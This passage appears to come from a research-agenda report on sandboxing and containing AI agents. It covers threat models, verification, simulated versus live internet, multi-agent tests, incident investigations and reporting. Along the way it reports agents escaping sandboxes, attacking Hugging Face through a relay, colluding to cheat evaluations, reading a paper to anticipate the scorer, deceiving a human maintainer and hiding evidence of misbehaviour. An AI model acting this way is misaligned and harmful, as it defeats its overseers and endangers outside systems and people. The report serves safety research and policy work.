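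Hiding the tests from a developer would stop it from preparing its model for them, but could also weaken containment. Anthropic discovered its incidents by reading its own transcripts of a partner's exercises. A developer that could not see the tests would have to trust the evaluator to notice a break-in. The Singapore contributors leave open how much access suits which evaluation, but developers may need at least some access to dangerous hacking tests.

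### Stated threat models

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, what it might want and what needs protection. When UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in 2025, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. A year later, OpenAI was designing for agents that find unknown flaws, share their discoveries and attack the controls themselves. A sandbox that is adequate for the first kind of agent could be nearly useless against the second, so calling it "secure" means little unless its operator describes the kind of agent it is meant to contain.

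The records of a test need protection too. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) considers attacks on the evaluation apparatus and on the evidence it produces, alongside more familiar threats such as failed isolation. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started covering up evidence of misbehaviour (METR, *Updates*).

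*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviewed 99 sources and found no framework that treated a capable agent, its test environment and the response to an incident as one system. Siddik suggests a protocol that others could inspect. The evaluator would state the objective and scope, list every tool, credential and outbound route, and test those routes before the run. The evaluator would also keep the network records and transcripts, and decide in advance who can pause the test and who has to notify others.

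None of this requires new science. Agreeing on a list of outbound routes would probably have shown Irregular and its customers that they disagreed about internet access. Evaluators would make progress just by publishing such a list with each score, with sensitive details removed.

### Isolation that others can verify

The Singapore Consensus calls for research on quantitative safety assurances like those engineers give for jet engines and nuclear reactors. One approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. The Consensus says such proofs might cover containment measures, but that current methods are not practical for frontier AI systems.

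It is probably easier to prove that a sandbox works as intended than that the model inside it behaves well, because a proof needs a specification. The sandbox's designers can specify that no traffic may leave except to one address, but nobody can write a complete specification of good behaviour.

Researchers have begun to evaluate the individual parts of a sandbox. *AI Code Sandboxes* compares isolation software on measures such as how much of it is exposed to attack, its history of disclosed flaws and how quickly its developers issue patches. UK AISI has released the code for SandboxEscapeBench, so operators can run its escape tests themselves. But OpenAI's containment failed in July through a shared service, and Irregular's environments had an open connection. Operators would not have found either problem by evaluating each component separately.

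Verification also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that a gap can open through human error or several unrelated changes over days or weeks. The programme should aim to produce a failure rate for a complete environment, including shared services, that the operator measures again after important changes and that outsiders can check. Demonstrating a very low rate takes hundreds of thousands of runs without a failure, so even a partial proof would save a lot of testing.

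Some of the gap has little to do with research. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* notes that the largest providers typically use stronger isolation such as Firecracker or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers because they are fast and compatible.

### Live, recorded or simulated internet

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants test environments to be realistic and also safe enough for studying dangerous group behaviour. These aims conflict most clearly when an evaluator decides what kind of internet to give an agent, for example to test whether it will stay within scope during a hacking exercise that requires some online research.

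| Internet in the test | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Real sites and people, who respond | The agent can harm outsiders, and nobody can repeat the test exactly |
| Recorded copy | Real pages, the same for every agent | Pages cannot respond, and some will be missing |
| Simulated | Sites and people that respond, with no outsiders at risk | The agent may conclude, correctly, that nothing is real |

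Live access can reveal behaviour such as an agent's attempt to deceive a maintainer in UK AISI's July test. The maintainer was a real person who had the chance to refuse but had not agreed to take part in the test.

A recorded copy is much safer, and every agent sees the same pages, which makes results easier to compare. But an agent cannot open an account or write to anyone in a recording. If it needs a page that nobody saved, the task may become impossible, which gives the agent a reason to probe its surroundings.

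A web cache that still fetches pages on request gives agents live access to the web, unlike a recording. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to publish material on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Under its new rules, workloads outside the high-risk category get live fetching only case by case. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the affected research environment after the attack, though its longer-term plan does not rule out such services.

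An evaluator can use another AI model to play the websites and people in a simulated internet, and so test how an agent treats strangers without involving real ones. But it is hard to know what to conclude when an agent correctly says that a company is simulated and then attacks it. When METR (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside companies, it put little weight on synthetic demonstrations or on benchmarks of what models are inclined to do.

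A recording is probably good enough when an agent only needs to read documentation. It cannot show whether the agent respects outsiders, because it contains nobody to deceive and no working system to attack. A simulation can test this, but its results are open to doubt. A live test gives better evidence but puts other people at risk. An evaluator therefore has good reason to start with a simulation and keep live tests for questions the simulation cannot settle.

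Better research could make those live tests rarer. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants a principled account of when to trust conclusions from a simulation, and offers to fund methods that use data from real deployments to build and check environments. Researchers can't yet measure realism well. A survey by Chhabra and colleagues, cited in *AI Code Sandboxes*, lists the fidelity of sandboxes and emulated environments as an open measurement problem. Anthropic says that testing alignment in a way that represents a model's behaviour in use is also an open measurement problem.

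A simulation that correctly predicted which models would later overstep their limits in real use would be a major advance. So far, researchers have little more than the rough comparison between Claude Mythos 5's simulated and live runs.

### Many agents over long periods

The Foundation is particularly interested in groups of agents that work for different people. It wants researchers to give these agents realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and ways to communicate, and to observe them over long periods. Existing studies have mostly used simplified games and simulated social settings.

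The Singapore Consensus explains that group failures are hard to study because they often emerge unexpectedly and researchers struggle to reproduce them in a laboratory. A self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people, for example, may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. The Consensus adds that developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle competing or hostile agents. Older research on groups of learning agents has produced methods for encouraging cooperation, but nobody has yet transferred them to the leading models.

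A small group of agents may also be a poor guide to how a large one behaves. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, while the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's July message board could form 719,400. In a test with ten agents, a researcher might never see an agent whose message prompts the others to act.

Large groups are expensive to test. If each agent cost $10 to run (an invented figure), a test with 1,200 agents would cost $12,000. Agents that share a message board influence one another, so for many purposes the whole test would count as one observation instead of 1,200. Collecting 100 such observations would cost $1.2 million.

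The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests cutting costs by using smaller models trained to imitate the leading ones. These might reproduce ordinary conversation but miss the rare behaviour that matters. For example, a smaller imitation of the research model that led the Hugging Face attack might not have behaved the same way. Researchers would have to check the substitutes against groups of full-sized models before relying on them.

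The Foundation wants testbeds on which researchers can compare different safeguards. A good one would let them reliably reproduce something like the July attack in a closed environment and see which protections prevent it. Anthropic's simplified version did not achieve this, because none of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

### Shared measures of failure

Researchers cannot compare sandboxes if they count different things as failures, as AISI and Anthropic did. Public databases can also blur these differences. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, says that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped controlled environments, although Anthropic's cases involved open paths.

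The federal guidance offers one set of shared terms, "control incident" and "near-miss". METR found that agents routinely acted deceptively or overreached when faced with hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A simple count of incidents would not separate these two kinds of behaviour.

The Singapore Consensus recommends that evaluation reports describe the system version, environment, task, how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities and what counted as success. The reports should also include the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. For loss of control, it favours measuring a model's component abilities, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown, under stated conditions, including the budget. It also warns that the worst behaviour seen in a test is only a lower bound on the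 worst a model could do.

*AI Sandboxes* lists as a separate research problem how to produce evidence that different organisations can exchange and use. Having two teams score the same transcripts independently would be a good check on any shared measure. If they reported different numbers of failures, a comparison between their sandboxes would mean little.

### Access to models, transcripts and staff

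On 28 July, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Under it, outside researchers could run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour. They would be given complete transcripts or the original environments, and would interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the resulting model changed.

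The investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner.

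Parts of this already happen. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, in work published in March. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to the full proposal.

The biggest gap in the Hugging Face investigation was the lack of access to the research model. According to a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a forum post about the findings, the investigators could not query the model that led the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had encrypted the model and restricted access. Restricting a model that has broken into another company makes sense, but it also prevents the kind of reruns that led Anthropic to reverse its first judgement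 of its own incidents. OpenAI reports that it moved the saved versions of the model to restricted storage, so a later investigation may still be possible.

Outsiders with this much access need strong security of their own. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An investigator who reruns a dangerous model also needs a sandbox at least as good as the one that failed.

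Access to staff matters because people made many of the mistakes. The Singapore contributors think established methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and they call for research into why organisations leave safeguards out or apply them badly. That question was outside the scope of the July investigation.

Independent researchers could show the value of deeper access by rerunning a model from a real incident and confirming or overturning the developer's explanation. METR may be the first to do so, through its investigation at Anthropic.

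### Incident reporting

Competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data, and the Singapore Consensus says that AI companies and governments have a similar shared interest in reporting incidents. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, is a partial example of such reporting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The report is valuable, but the count does not show how often such incidents happen, and the companies controlled much of the information behind it.

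Governments have weaker tools for incidents that are serious but not catastrophic. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, says incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk are a challenge for US lawmakers. In one response, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

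A letter like that can bring out important facts, but only about an incident the senator has already heard of. Researchers need the same information from every company, including near misses and the number of runs searched. A system for reporting it would be useful if it spread a warning before anyone was harmed. For example, if OpenAI had reported the message board that its staff saw in May, other developers could have checked their own shared services.

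### Money, computing power and staff

METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money will fund a wide range of work, including measuring what agents can do, evaluating monitors and investigating incidents, so only part of it will go towards questions about containment.

The July investigation used roughly $22,000 worth of computing for each person-day at OpenAI's offices, which gives some idea of the costs. The computing did not replace expert staff. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators as saying that their AI agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The investigators depended on OpenAI, the company they were investigating, for computing as well as access.

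The necessary specialists are also hard to find. OpenAI thinks such incidents can require expertise in alignment, safety, security and model training, and few outside groups have all four. Research on defences may also get less attention than research on what models can do. Siddik's collection of sources, which was not exhaustive, included 27 on capability tests and 17 on defence.

Independent investigators would be in a much stronger position if they could pay for their own computing. Evaluators also need time. Irregular often had two or three days for its tests, and a bigger budget for models would not have given it longer.

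### Objections to sandbox research

Research on breaking out of sandboxes could help attackers or teach future models how to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* released its benchmark so that defenders could track what models can do and choose suitable sandboxes. The release is defensible because attackers can already read about the types of weakness the benchmark uses. The risk of teaching models is harder to dismiss. Agents in OpenAI's July test, for example, used the published ExploitGym paper to guess what the scorer would check.

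Restricting dangerous information can also hinder defenders, however. Siddik reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. Researchers have good reason to withhold working exploits and the details of tests still in use. But failure rates and general descriptions of what went wrong are much less useful to attackers, and operators need them to choose their protections.

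A deeper objection is that sandboxes will fail against far more capable systems, so the effort should go into alignment or into slowing development. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Anthropic agrees that secure infrastructure will only ever be one of several necessary layers. Better containment could even increase the danger if it gave developers the confidence to build systems they would otherwise have avoided. The Singapore Consensus similarly warns of "safetywashing", or justifying work as safety research when it brings no net safety benefit. It points out that methods for overseeing very capable systems could also help developers build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

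This is a strong argument against relying on sandboxes to hold a superintelligent system, but a weaker one for neglecting them now, because alignment researchers need somewhere to test models that may misbehave. Anthropic's experiment with a model it had deliberately trained to cheat would have been reckless on a live network. Sandbox research would still be needed if AI development slowed down. Anthropic supports coordinated and verifiable pacing of AI development partly because it would give safety and security research time to catch up, and that time would be worth little if nobody did the research.

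Companies may also refuse to share what outsiders need. OpenAI declined to give lawmakers its logs, and Redwood Research says that OpenAI's feedback on the July investigation led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone, beyond the redactions. But four companies cooperated with METR's May report, and Anthropic has since agreed to much broader access. Double-blind infrastructure could remove one reason for refusing, the fear of losing a valuable model.

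A research programme would not make a reluctant company cooperate. The Singapore contributors write that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls for institutions comparable to nuclear regulators, with the authority to inspect facilities. It claims that the United States did not wait for a meltdown before creating one, but the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, fourteen years after the core of an experimental army reactor melted in a fatal accident. The case for inspection powers does not depend on that history, because a company can end voluntary access whenever it becomes inconvenient.

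Some of the research can go ahead without the companies' permission. The Singapore Consensus cites estimates that models with freely downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and researchers can run them in their own sandboxes. But models' ability to escape has improved so quickly that a sandbox that contains the open models may not contain the newest closed ones. Testing whether it does will still require the companies' consent or a law.
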